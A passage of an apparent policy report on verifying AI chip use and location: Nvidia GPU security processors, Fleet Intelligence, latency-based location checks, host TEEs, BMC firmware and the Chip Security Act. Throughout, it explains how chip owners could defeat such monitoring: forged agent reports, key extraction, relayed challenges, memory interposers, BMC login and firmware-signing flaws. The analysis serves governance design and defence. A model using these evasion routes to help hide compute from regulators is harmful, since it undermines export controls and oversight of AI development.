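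Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that full confidential mode disables the performance counters because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer is doing. A governance processor might use the same counters to measure or classify a workload, and the white paper does not say whether the GSP's own firmware can still read them. Nvidia offers a development mode that keeps the encryption on and unblocks the counters, so encryption and the counters can technically work together, but a customer might reasonably object to a monitor that uses a known side channel.

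Outsiders also have little chance of checking the code. When a user of Nvidia's forum asked how SEC2 and the copy engines worked, in the thread *About CE and SEC2*, the reply was "we do not document these further". Public sources disagree even on what FMC stands for. The Linux kernel documentation expands it as "Falcon Microcontroller", while Gu and colleagues expand it as "First Mutable Code". A treaty partner would be unlikely to accept this much uncertainty about a device monitoring its own data centres.

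Only Nvidia can sign the firmware, so owners cannot install an altered version without defeating secure boot. But this also makes everyone else dependent on one American company. Nvidia could sign firmware that ignored certain customers, either by choice or on its government's orders. If it also added the new hashes to its list of approved values, a verifier who relied on that list would not detect the change.

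One partial remedy needs no new hardware. If Nvidia let inspectors examine the source code and compile it themselves, they could calculate the correct hashes and keep their own list. An attestation from any other version would then fail their check, even with a valid Nvidia signature. Inspectors would still have to trust Nvidia's device certificates, because the company could certify a key that did not belong to a real GPU. They would also have to trust that the silicon matched its design.

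The remaining weakness is to physical attacks. Nvidia's threat model for confidential computing includes basic ones, such as using a device to record traffic on the PCIe link, but excludes sophisticated ones. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip's package to probe its internal connections. They note that the dense, multi-layer packaging makes this difficult and that the attempt will often destroy the chip. An owner with thousands of GPUs could accept losing a few. Since each GPU has its own device key, compromising one would not expose the others, although cluster limits would remain vulnerable.

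The threat model also excludes denial of service, which is reasonable for a cloud customer because the operator can always cut the power. But a GPU's owner could stop its reports from reaching a regulator. A metering rule would therefore have to treat missing reports as violations, and licensing firmware would have to stop the GPU when it received no valid licence.

Nvidia's processors are best suited to a regulator who already trusts Nvidia and oversees companies with a lot to lose from being caught. For an American regulator checking American cloud providers, a signed meter on the GSP could be a reasonable early step, particularly alongside occasional inspections. A Chinese verifier would have much less reason to accept the same meter without access to its source code, and neither country could rely on it against a government willing to take chips apart in a laboratory.

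## Governance software on the host CPU and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Software on the host CPU is the fastest way to get a governance operation into existing data centres. It only needs to be installed, whereas Nvidia would have to write and sign new code to put a meter in the GPU's firmware. Host software can also already request a signed statement of identity and firmware from the GPU. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence product works along these lines, and in November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use it.

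The server's owner administers the host CPU and can stop the governance software, change it or feed it false data, so a verifier can rely only on the parts of a report that the owner could not have made up.

### What Fleet Intelligence reports

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves to catch power spikes, overheating and failing parts. It became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), and Nvidia does not charge for it.

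The customer installs a small program, the agent, on each server that contains GPUs, and the agent sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The readings cover the GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed, utilisation, memory and error codes, along with data on the host's CPU, disks, network and drivers, according to the notes that accompany the agent's source code (NVIDIA, 2026). The agent only reads data and cannot change settings. Operators see the results on a dashboard, where they can group servers into "compute zones" by the physical or cloud location they gave at enrolment.

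The GPU signs only a small part of this information. Once a day, or on request, the agent collects each GPU's attestation report and forwards it to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or a fail. According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service, it also issues signed tokens that other software can check.

| Information | Where it comes from | What prevents the owner from falsifying it |
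|---|---|---|
| Power, temperature, utilisation and errors | The GPU, through monitoring tools on the host | No GPU signature that Nvidia describes |
| Drivers, network, disks and containers | The host's operating system | Nothing, if the owner controls that system |
| GPU identity and firmware | The GPU's attestation functions | The GPU's signature |
| Compute zone | The operator's enrolment | Nothing in the enrolment itself |

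An owner could make a busy GPU look idle by editing the agent to report lower utilisation. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects, but a regulator who reads it still doesn't know whether a particular server runs that code or an altered copy. The GPU's attestation covers the GPU's own firmware, not a program on the host.

The signed part also has limits. Fleet Intelligence runs on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but NVIDIA supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For a Hopper chip, the regulator must rely on what the host reports. According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* guide, the agent's attestation is also limited to systems that are not in confidential-computing mode. Outside that mode, the host can alter the GPU's registers and memory, as Gu and colleagues found. A pass therefore gives good evidence that the GPU is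 genuine and its firmware approved, but much weaker evidence about what the GPU has been doing.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Nvidia's software can also estimate a GPU's location. Before the release, TRT World reported that, according to an Nvidia official, the software would use the GPU's confidential-computing functions and measure communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs.

Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains the general method of location verification in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times its signed reply. GPS would work poorly because its signals don't get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

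Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a reply comes back after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have covered at most 2,000 km in total, which has to include both directions:

maximum distance = (10 ms × 200 km per ms) ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

If a chip is meant to be in Malaysia and the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, a reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, about 1,900 km away, would take at least 19 milliseconds. A reply in 10 milliseconds would therefore rule out Hainan, but one in 25 milliseconds would not show where the chip is, because even a chip near the landmark could take that long if the network were busy or the owner delayed the reply.

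The real distance is usually well below the maximum because cables take detours, routers add delays, and the chip needs time to sign. Every millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the bound, and the verifier can subtract that time only if it knows the chip's minimum signing time. But the 200 km figure is for signals in glass. Radio travels through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so an owner with a chain of microwave links could in principle answer within 10 milliseconds from almost 1,500 km away. A cautious verifier would use this larger radius, which still excludes Hainan.

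Some places need much tighter timing. The Chinese mainland is less than 200 km from Taipei, so a landmark there would have to receive replies in well under two milliseconds to show that a chip was still in Taiwan. The method therefore needs landmarks close to large data centres. IAPS estimates that a worldwide system would take 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Its researchers think the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. A demonstration on H100s used servers from Google's ordinary cloud service, which suggests that the landmarks could cost less than IAPS estimates. These sums are small compared with the $1 billion of Nvidia chips that secretly reached China in three months, according to a Financial Times investigation cited in the same article.

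A fast reply to the landmark's challenge proves that the signing key is nearby, but it proves that the chip is nearby only if the key cannot leave the chip. An owner might move the chip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, and leave an ordinary computer behind to answer the landmark. If the key is still inside the chip, that computer must forward each challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, which adds at least 25 milliseconds, so the trick fails. If the owner has extracted the key, the computer in Kuala Lumpur can sign the challenge itself within about a millisecond, and nothing in its reply shows that the chip has moved.

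If the agent on the host answers the landmark and the GPU's attestation arrives separately, a computer in Kuala Lumpur could give the quick answer while the slower attestation came from Shenzhen. To prevent this, the GPU has to sign the landmark's fresh challenge, and the landmark has to time the exchange until that signature arrives. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its attestation tool shows that the tool accepts a challenge as an input, so part of the mechanism exists. But a GPU that took 50 milliseconds to produce a full attestation report would add 5,000 km to the bound on its distance from the landmark. A useful location check may need a shorter, faster signature than the one Nvidia's GPUs produce for checking firmware.

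### Nvidia's requirement for overseas providers

Fleet Intelligence was voluntary for most of 2026. In November, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol in it to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used the software, and had not said whether existing partners would have to enrol.

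Nvidia went further on 30 November, when it said in a statement that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neocloud providers (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. The stated purpose is to let these customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia also promised to continue checking customers' sites after shipment.

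According to the statement, the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a modest number for a company whose own cloud fleet contains hundreds of thousands. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any enforcement procedure or penalty. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia has not given a start date or said how it will verify locations during audits.

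The requirement should be most useful against an established provider that wants to buy more chips. If Nvidia has sold such a provider 10,000 GPUs and only 6,000 report, the provider has to explain why, and Nvidia can withhold the provider's next order until inspectors have found the other 4,000. This requires sales records, a unique identity for each GPU and a supplier willing to lose business, but not a secure processor on the host.

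Smugglers often work through shell companies and distributors, which Grunewald describes as importing GPUs legally into a third country, relabeling them, shipping them to China and disappearing. These buyers never have to install the agent, and future orders don't matter to a shell company that has already disappeared. A chip's location is also weak evidence of who uses it, because a Chinese developer can rent a GPU that never leaves Malaysia. The Commerce Department tried to close this gap with separate rules on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026.

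### What a TEE on the host adds

A trusted execution environment on the host CPU could largely address the owner's ability to alter the agent. Intel's SGX protects a single program in an enclave, while Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. In each case the CPU signs a measurement of the software inside, so a verifier could check that a server was running the approved agent and accept reports only from that agent.

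The readings also need protection on their way from the GPU to the agent, which confidential-computing mode provides. Intel, which has a commercial interest in the matter, advises checking the CPU and GPU together because the GPU's protected mode relies on the CPU's TEE to establish trust in the GPU and manage the data between them. A regulator would probably want this joint check with confidential mode on, but Fleet Intelligence does not currently offer that because its attestation works only with confidential mode off.

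The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) presents a small working prototype of governance code in a TEE, which predates Fleet Intelligence. The institute built it with Mithril Security, a startup, for cases where a company lends a valuable AI model to a borrower who will run it on the borrower's own servers. The model ran inside an SGX enclave, so the borrower could use it but not copy its weights. The enclave reported to the lender how much computing the borrower had done, and the lender could switch the model off. The prototype used Intel CPUs instead of GPUs, which made it too slow for serious use, and its developers acknowledged that some hardware attacks still needed mitigation.

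The off-switch was effective because the borrower wanted the model and would lose it by removing the enclave that held it. A governance agent that only monitors a server gives the owner no such reason to keep it.

A server with eight GPUs has 5,760 GPU-hours in a 30-day month. If an agent running inside a sound TEE signs a record of 4,000 GPU-hours of permitted work, the record is good evidence that the work happened, but it is no evidence about the other 1,760 GPU-hours. The owner could have restarted the server without the agent and trained something else, because the GPUs accept jobs from an ordinary driver as well as from one inside a TEE.

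To close this gap, the GPU would have to refuse work that the agent had not approved, or at least keep its own running total to compare with the agent's record. Either function would require new firmware on the GPU, which the quick host-based approach was meant to avoid. A regulator could instead look for signs of the missing hours outside the server, such as in the building's electricity use. This would reveal a large unexplained training run more easily than a few hours of use on one server.

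### Physical attacks on server TEEs

Even the signed record is only as trustworthy as the CPU's protection. Three academic projects broke that protection in 2025 with cheap equipment: *Battering RAM* (De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues), *WireTap* (Seto, Duran and colleagues) and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues). Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory.

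| Attack | Products affected | Equipment cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | About $50 | Access to protected memory on Intel; defeat of attestation on AMD |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Theft of an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Theft of secret keys, including Intel attestation keys |

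TEE.fail is the most relevant attack for current AI servers because it works against DDR5 memory, which they use. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its system software. A server's owner already has both, though a thief in someone else's data centre would find them hard to get.

The attack also affected Nvidia's GPUs, although the researchers did not extract a key from a GPU. An attacker with a stolen Intel key can forge the CPU's statement that a virtual machine is running inside a TEE. Nvidia's confidential computing depends on that statement, so the researchers could make a GPU workload appear protected when it was not.

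The effect of TEE.fail on a governance check depends on which key the check uses. The attack does not break a location check that relies only on a key inside the GPU, but it does break a record of GPU-hours signed by an agent on the host, because the owner could write any total and attach convincing evidence that the approved agent had produced it. The owner would not have to fit an interposer to every server, because they could use one stolen CPU key to forge attestations for software on other machines until the manufacturer revokes the key or the verifier notices that too many reports come from the same processor.

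Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this type fall outside what their products promise to resist, and AMD said that it did not plan to release mitigations. Nvidia sets a similar limit for its own confidential computing. This position is defensible for companies whose customers rent machines in guarded buildings, but it gives a regulator little assurance when the guards work for the company under suspicion.

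The weakness is difficult to fix permanently because it lies in how these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, and the hardware does not adequately check whether someone has replaced the encrypted data. New keys would help only until the owner repeated the attack. A lasting fix would require new processors with a different memory-encryption design, and servers already in use would stay exposed until their owners replaced them. In the meantime, a regulator could put seals or cameras around the memory modules, but it would then rely on physical inspection for much of the protection the TEE was meant to provide.

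### The Chip Security Act

The proposed US Chip Security Act would legally require some form of location check for exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among those behind the House version. Asianet Newsable reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. By November, the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

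Citing people familiar with the negotiations, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval the bill needed agreed to include it in the final defence package. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has done so every year for half a century, so the bill was likely to become law.

The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or monitor the inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion. Infobae, drawing on reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists site inspections, sworn company statements and signals from the chips as acceptable methods. The signals would be the hardest to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University,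 judged them the cheapest. But if the Commerce Department accepted sworn statements, a company could comply without a secure processor.

The Act has no provision for disabling a chip found in the wrong country. Foster plans a separate bill for 2027 under which advanced chips would need a valid licence to operate.

The chip industry has opposed the Act on technical and commercial grounds. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider what they called "burdensome" tracking requirements and to commission a feasibility review first. In March 2026 the association, whose members include Nvidia, described the required mechanisms as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) repeats this description with approval.

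The claim that location verification is infeasible has become hard to defend. Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, although he concedes that they never put this in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Stronger evidence is that Nvidia now plans to require its customers to use a location-verification tool. Some critics also argued that the Act's 180-day deadline was unrealistic because major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. That objection would be strong if the checks needed new silicon, but James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute replied that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key. IAPS thinks a rollout could take as little as six months.

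Neither the timing method nor the agent has been tested against an owner with money and a reason to cheat. The H100 demonstration showed only that the timing method works, and the 100,000 enrolled GPUs show only that the agent can run at scale.

Better software would not answer the commercial objection. The former congressman who wrote the Townhall article compares the Act with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He fears that AI customers will likewise avoid American chips, and points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Those figures show that Huawei is growing, but not that tracking is the cause. The United States was restricting sales of Nvidia's best chips to China throughout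 that period, which gave Chinese buyers a much more direct reason to choose Huawei.

### China's questions about backdoors

Chinese officials had their own objection. In summer 2025, while American lawmakers were promoting the Act, China's cybersecurity regulator asked Nvidia whether its chips contained backdoors that would give the United States access to Chinese systems.

Nvidia wrote in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). It argued that any such feature would give hackers a way in. When it announced Fleet Intelligence four months later, it repeated the denial and added that its GPUs had no tracking hardware.

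The denial is compatible with the kind of location check described above. Signing a challenge gives the sender no control over the chip, and a landmark can estimate the chip's location without seeing the customer's data. Fleet Intelligence is also a visible program that the customer installs, not a secret device. The word "optional" is less accurate now that some overseas providers will have to run it.

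A Chinese data centre could still have good reasons to refuse. Its engineers can read the agent's source code, but they cannot inspect the GPU firmware that signs the evidence or the Nvidia service that checks it. Even if there were no backdoor, the data centre would be sending an American company regular reports on how many GPUs it has and how heavily it uses them, and one of the stated uses of these reports is US government audits.

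## Server management controllers

A server's baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own processor, memory and firmware, so it keeps running when the owner shuts the server down or wipes its disks, either of which stops software on the host CPU. Nearly every data-centre server has a BMC, and it already measures how much power the server draws. A governance operation could therefore run on the BMC without new chips or going through the host.

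BMC firmware has a poor security record. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that NVIDIA's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centres and developed nine working exploits. A compromised BMC is also hard to notice, because antivirus and monitoring programs run on the host, above the layer the attacker controls. Researchers warn that such an attacker could remain even after the owner reinstalls the operating system (InfoQ, 2026).

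### What a management controller does

Nvidia's *Redfish APIs Support* describes what an administrator can do through the baseboard management controller (BMC) of the DGX B300, a server with eight GPUs. Using Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers, the administrator can read the power, temperature and cooling sensors, cap power use, choose which drive the server starts from, install firmware and switch the machine off. The BMC's firmware inventory has 66 entries.

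Nvidia's HGX multi-GPU boards have their own similar controller, the HGX Management Controller (HMC). The HMC manages the GPU board, while the BMC manages the whole server. Administrators still go through the BMC to read the GPU board's sensors or update its firmware.

Server makers have traditionally soldered the BMC to the main board. The Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) standard puts it on a plug-in card along with the server's security functions, so an operator can replace the card and keep the board. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs, mostly follows this standard. Its card is about 10% smaller than the standard size but has the same electrical connections.

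A treaty body could in principle design its own card and fit it to servers already running. Petrie and Aarne think this might be simpler than changing other components, because the card matters less to the accelerator's performance and already receives readings such as power use. They also suggest the card might be able to read the accelerator's memory over PCIe, at least when confidential-computing mode is off.

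Power data from BMCs is useful because a verifier can compare it with a record kept outside the server, such as the electricity bill. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 servers that each draw 12 kW while training a model and 2 kW while idle. Over a 30-day month, they would use 8.64 million kWh if they trained continuously and 1.44 million kWh if they stayed idle. An owner who trained all month but made every BMC report that its server was idle would have to explain a gap of 7.2 million kWh between the BMC data and the bill.

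The monthly total does not show whether the work was training or another heavy workload, such as answering customers' queries. Petrie and Aarne suggest that patterns in power use could help identify the type of workload, and mention a prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements. An ordinary BMC's sensors, which are meant to detect overheating and failing power supplies, may be too slow to capture these patterns.

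### Why its readings are easier to falsify

According to Petrie and Aarne, the main drawback of a DC-SCM card is that it is not on the main data path. Training data and model weights travel between the CPU, the GPUs and the network cards without passing through the BMC. The BMC receives information about the workload only indirectly, from sensors and from messages that other components send it.

An owner could therefore tamper with the wires that carry the readings. Putting the governance processor on a plug-in card makes it easy to install but also easy to remove. The owner could take out the treaty body's card, connect it to a device that imitates an idle server, and put an ordinary card in its place. The treaty body would keep receiving correctly signed reports about a server that did not exist.

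Petrie and Aarne also describe power use as difficult to falsify without physical modifications. This is true of the electricity a server draws, but a report of power use is reliable only if the BMC runs trustworthy firmware. An owner who can alter the firmware can change the reported figures on every server without physically modifying any of them. The case for using BMCs therefore depends heavily on whether they can keep out unauthorised users and firmware.

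### The AMI login flaw

Many server makers build their BMC firmware on MegaRAC, a product of the American company AMI. SecurityWeek reports that AMI's BMC software is present in millions of devices from makers including Dell, HPE, Huawei, Lenovo and Nvidia. A single flaw in AMI's software can therefore affect servers from many competing companies.

In March 2025, the firmware-security company Eclypsium disclosed a vulnerability in baseboard management controllers (BMCs), CVE-2024-54085. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* explains that an attacker could bypass the login of the BMC's Redfish interface and gain full control. The attacker needed only to reach that interface, over the network or from the server's own host. They could then install malware or altered firmware, trap the server in endless restarts or permanently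 damage components on its board.

Eclypsium gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 for systems connected directly to the internet, and found roughly 1,000 such systems that were potentially vulnerable. Its researchers confirmed the flaw on an Asus server and on HPE's Cray XD670, which holds eight Nvidia GPUs.

AMI had already patched a similar login flaw in 2023. Eclypsium found the new one while building on the 2023 research, but could not tell whether the first patch was incomplete or a later change caused the problem. Eclypsium says that the earlier research benefited from a leak of AMI's source code, and that the leak made further discoveries more likely.

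AMI sent its patch to the server makers, each of which had to build it into its own update. Operators then had to take their servers offline to install that update. Eclypsium knew of no attacks when it published, but on 25 June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's podcast episode *BTS #54*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's record, *CVE-2024-54085*, gives 16 July as the deadline for applying the fix or abandoning the product. The CISA listing does not show how many servers the attackers reached.

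A server's owner normally has the BMC's password, so doesn't need to bypass the login. But if a regulator ran governance software on the BMC, it would have to keep the administrator account for itself. An owner could have used this flaw to take the account back from the server's own host, without laboratory equipment. Data centres tend to buy thousands of identical servers, so the same method would probably have worked on all of them.

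### Supermicro's three attempts at a fix

A flaw that bears even more directly on governance let BMCs from Supermicro, a large maker of AI servers, accept firmware that the company had not approved. An attacker needed an administrator account on the BMC, but not physical access, to gain lasting control of both the BMC and the main server.

Before a Supermicro BMC installs an update, it checks a digital signature. The update file contains a table that lists which parts of the file the signature covers. The BMC computes a fingerprint of those parts and compares it with the signature. But the BMC took this table from the uploaded file without checking that it was genuine, so an attacker who supplied a different table could make the BMC check one set of data and later run another.

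Nvidia's security researchers found the first version of the flaw, CVE-2024-10237, which Supermicro patched in January 2025. The patch limited what the table could contain, but the BMC would still accept a table that Supermicro had not written. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025), from the firmware-security company Binarly, showed that altered firmware could therefore still pass the BMC's check.

Binarly found a similar flaw in a newer line of Supermicro boards with a separate root-of-trust feature. The signature check ran in an isolated part of the BMC, but this did not help because the check itself was wrong. The root of trust also failed to catch the altered firmware because, at BMC startup, it verified only the bootloader, the first program to run, and not the operating-system kernel that the bootloader then loaded.

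Supermicro released new patches for both kinds of board, and Binarly bypassed those as well. According to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, the company reported the bypass on the newer boards in October 2025 and found that those boards also still accepted an older, vulnerable release.

The third set of patches followed in January 2026. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, concludes that these finally work, because the signature must now cover the table that the BMC actually uses. The patches also block downgrades to older firmware. Supermicro lists more than 100 affected products and says it knows of no malicious use.

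Ivanov found two remaining weaknesses. Supermicro kept the same signing key, so its old, vulnerable releases still have valid signatures and only the other checks block them. On the newer boards, Supermicro put the new check in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of the isolated part, so an attacker with full control of that operating system might be able to bypass it.

The January 2026 flaws have a severity score of 7.2, lower than AMI's partly because an attacker needs high privileges. That requirement offers little protection for governance, because the server's owner already has those privileges. Throughout 2025, the owner of an affected server could have replaced the firmware of a BMC that was supposed to report on them, even though the BMC checked signatures.

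### Nvidia's board controller

A regulator might leave the owner in control of the BMC and run its checks on the HMC, which is closer to the GPUs. This would work only if a BMC administrator could not also control the HMC.

That separation failed on Nvidia's eight-GPU Hopper boards. NIST's *CVE-2024-0114 Detail* (2025) describes a flaw that could give a BMC administrator the same powers on the HMC, including running code and tampering with data. The entry classifies the cause as unsafe debug access. Nvidia disclosed the flaw in March 2025, according to GCVE (2025). The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates* (2025), an advisory from the same month, notes that Nvidia had released updates and lists the severity as 8.1.

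Six months later Nvidia disclosed a flaw with the same description in its next generation of products. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) names the GB200, GB300 and B300. The affected versions in GCVE's record include 0.6 for the B300 and a "dev drop" for the GB300, so Nvidia may have caught the problem while some of this firmware was still in development. Nvidia released updates in September 2025, according to TZ-CERT's *TZCERT-SU-25-2408 (NVIDIA Security Update)* (2025).

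A May 2026 bulletin concerned a flaw in a different microcontroller in the B300. Cybersecurity Help's *Hardware Internal or Debug Modes Allow Override of Locks* (2026) rates the flaw as low severity, lists denial of service as the likely result, and notes that a patch is available. The flaw is another case of debug functions weakening a lock on an Nvidia board, but it does not show that the HMC problem returned.

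None of these entries reports that an attacker forged a GPU's signature. An owner who controlled the HMC could falsify the temperature and power readings that pass through it, but the GPU's attestation key stays inside the GPU.

### Defending the controller

A common defence is a separate root-of-trust chip that checks the BMC's firmware. The chip typically keeps the BMC switched off until it has read the firmware from flash memory and verified the signature. The DGX B300 has one of these chips for the BMC and another for the host's start-up firmware. If such a chip's design were public, as with the open-source security processors OpenTitan and Caliptra, a treaty partner could inspect it.

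The root-of-trust chip protects only the code it checks, as Supermicro's unverified kernel shows. It also needs a reliable rule about old firmware versions. The DGX B300 normally installs firmware only if it is newer than the current version, but NVIDIA documents a setting that lets an administrator override this. The override is useful to operators who need to undo a faulty update. For governance, the chip itself would have to refuse vulnerable versions, whatever the administrator's settings.

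NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (2018), usually known by its number, SP 800-193, combines such measures in a three-part scheme:

- Protection means that only an authenticated update can change the firmware or the critical data it depends on.
- Detection means that the device checks whether its firmware is still authentic, normally before running it.
- Recovery means that the device can restore a good copy if the firmware fails the check.

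Protection, detection and recovery each depend on a component that the attacker cannot change. In the Supermicro case, protection failed because the update check approved altered firmware. Detection should have caught the altered firmware at the next start, but it covered only the bootloader. Recovery could not help because nothing had triggered it on the BMC.

The DGX B300 keeps firmware in two partitions. Once a new version has started successfully, an administrator can copy it to the second partition. This guards against a faulty update. But if malicious firmware passed the signature check and started normally, the same procedure could overwrite the last good copy.

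SP 800-193 was written for computers whose owners want them to run authentic firmware. Under a governance scheme, the owner may want to run altered firmware, and a regulator in another country cannot see what the baseboard management controller (BMC) detected or recovered from. The root-of-trust chip would therefore also have to answer a fresh challenge from the regulator by signing a statement of which firmware the BMC was running.

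Network isolation is the cheapest defence against outsiders. Eclypsium advises operators to keep BMCs off the public internet and to limit internal access to administrators. In the GB200's NVLink switch trays, NVIDIA gives the BMC its own network port and keeps management traffic separate from the system that controls the switch. But isolation does little against an owner, who runs the management network. The DGX B300 also supports an internal connection between the host and the BMC, and attackers could exploit the AMI flaw over such connections. Isolation also makes remote reporting harder, because the regulator needs a path into a network that operators are advised to close.

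Reducing the amount of code would help protect against both outsiders and owners. A modern BMC runs a full operating system with a web server, user accounts and remote access to disks, and a mistake in any of them can let an attacker in. Nvidia has removed some functions for security reasons, such as certain remote restart commands on the HMC. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting governance functions in a submodule of an existing component, because the submodule would be easier to audit than the whole component. On a DC-SCM card, the submodule could be a small separate processor with its own key, so that a flaw in the web server would not expose the code that signs reports.

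### What a management controller could credibly host

Even a perfectly secure BMC would depend on other components for its information. So a BMC is suited only to operations in which another component signs the important evidence or an inspector can check the BMC's figures from outside.

| Operation | What the controller could do | What the owner could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Attesting GPU identity and firmware | Pass the verifier's challenge to the GPU and return its signed reply | Block the reply, but not forge it |
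| Reporting power use and installed parts | Keep a signed log | Feed it false readings, at the risk of a mismatch with an outside meter or an inspection |
| Verifying location | Pass a timed challenge to the GPU | Delay the reply, which makes the estimate less precise |
| Enforcing licences | Cap the server's power or switch it off | Replace the controller with an ordinary one |
| Metering operations, checking cluster size or classifying workloads | Provide supporting evidence from power use | Hide or misdescribe work that the controller cannot observe |

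Relaying GPU attestations is the most credible of these, because a compromised BMC could not forge the GPU's signature. The BMC could also request attestations while the host's operating system was being reinstalled, as long as the GPUs had power. It could relay a location check too, but the slow route through the management hardware would make the location estimate less certain. The BMC's own signature would not show that the GPUs are still there, because the owner can leave the DC-SCM card that holds the BMC in Malaysia after moving the GPUs elsewhere.

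Power logs are worth collecting if the verifier also has a sealed electricity meter for the building. The meter would give a reliable total, and the logs would show which servers had used the power. An owner could still falsify the logs to attribute one server's power use to another, but could not easily hide a large training run.

The BMC already controls the server's power, so it could enforce licences by switching off unlicensed servers. This could work against a company that wants to keep buying chips and whose data centre is visited by inspectors. It would work against an owner willing to fit a different card only if the GPUs could not run without the approved one, and Nvidia would have to put that rule in the GPUs' own firmware.

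## Intel's Management Engine and AMD's Secure Processor

Intel and AMD each build a security processor into the silicon a server needs in order to start, so the server's owner can't remove or replace it like a management card. Intel has put its Management Engine in nearly all its chipsets since 2008, and AMD has put its Secure Processor in its CPUs since about 2013. Both run closed code that only the manufacturer can approve, as do the security processors on Nvidia's GPUs. Neither was designed for governance, but outside researchers have been attacking both for years, and their results give a fair idea of the attacks a similar governance processor would face.

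### What the two processors control

Intel's engine, now officially called the Converged Security and Management Engine, sits in the chipset, the chip that connects the CPU to much of the rest of the board. In smaller products it shares a chip with the CPU. It runs whenever the board has power, even if the computer is off. Intel (2020) lists the engine's jobs in a white paper on one of its flaws. The engine authenticates and loads firmware for other parts of the chipset, such as the power controller. Its Boot Guard feature checks the BIOS, the host's start-up firmware. The engine also protects keys for disk encryption, controls access to the chip's debug functions and proves its identity to remote servers.

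On many business PCs, the engine also runs Active Management Technology (AMT), which lets an IT department manage a machine remotely. On some servers it runs Node Manager, which measures and limits power use. Manufacturers also use the engine for capability licensing, in which they authorise features on chips they have already sold.

AMD's Secure Processor is a small ARM core inside the CPU with its own memory (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021, *One Glitch to Rule Them All*). It is the root of trust for the whole chip. On AMD's EPYC server processors, it also runs the firmware for SEV, the TEE that protects a whole virtual machine. Only the Secure Processor can access the keys that encrypt the virtual machine's memory. The latest version, SEV-SNP, treats the hypervisor as an adversary, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026). The Secure Processor signs SEV-SNP's attestations,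 which cover the virtual machine's initial state.

Owners cannot replace the code on either processor because each one's boot ROM accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer. AMD's boot ROM contains a fingerprint of AMD's public key. It loads the full key from flash memory, checks it against the fingerprint, and then uses it to verify the next program's signature. If an owner writes a different key to the flash, the processor stops loading firmware. AMD has turned down requests to publish the code.

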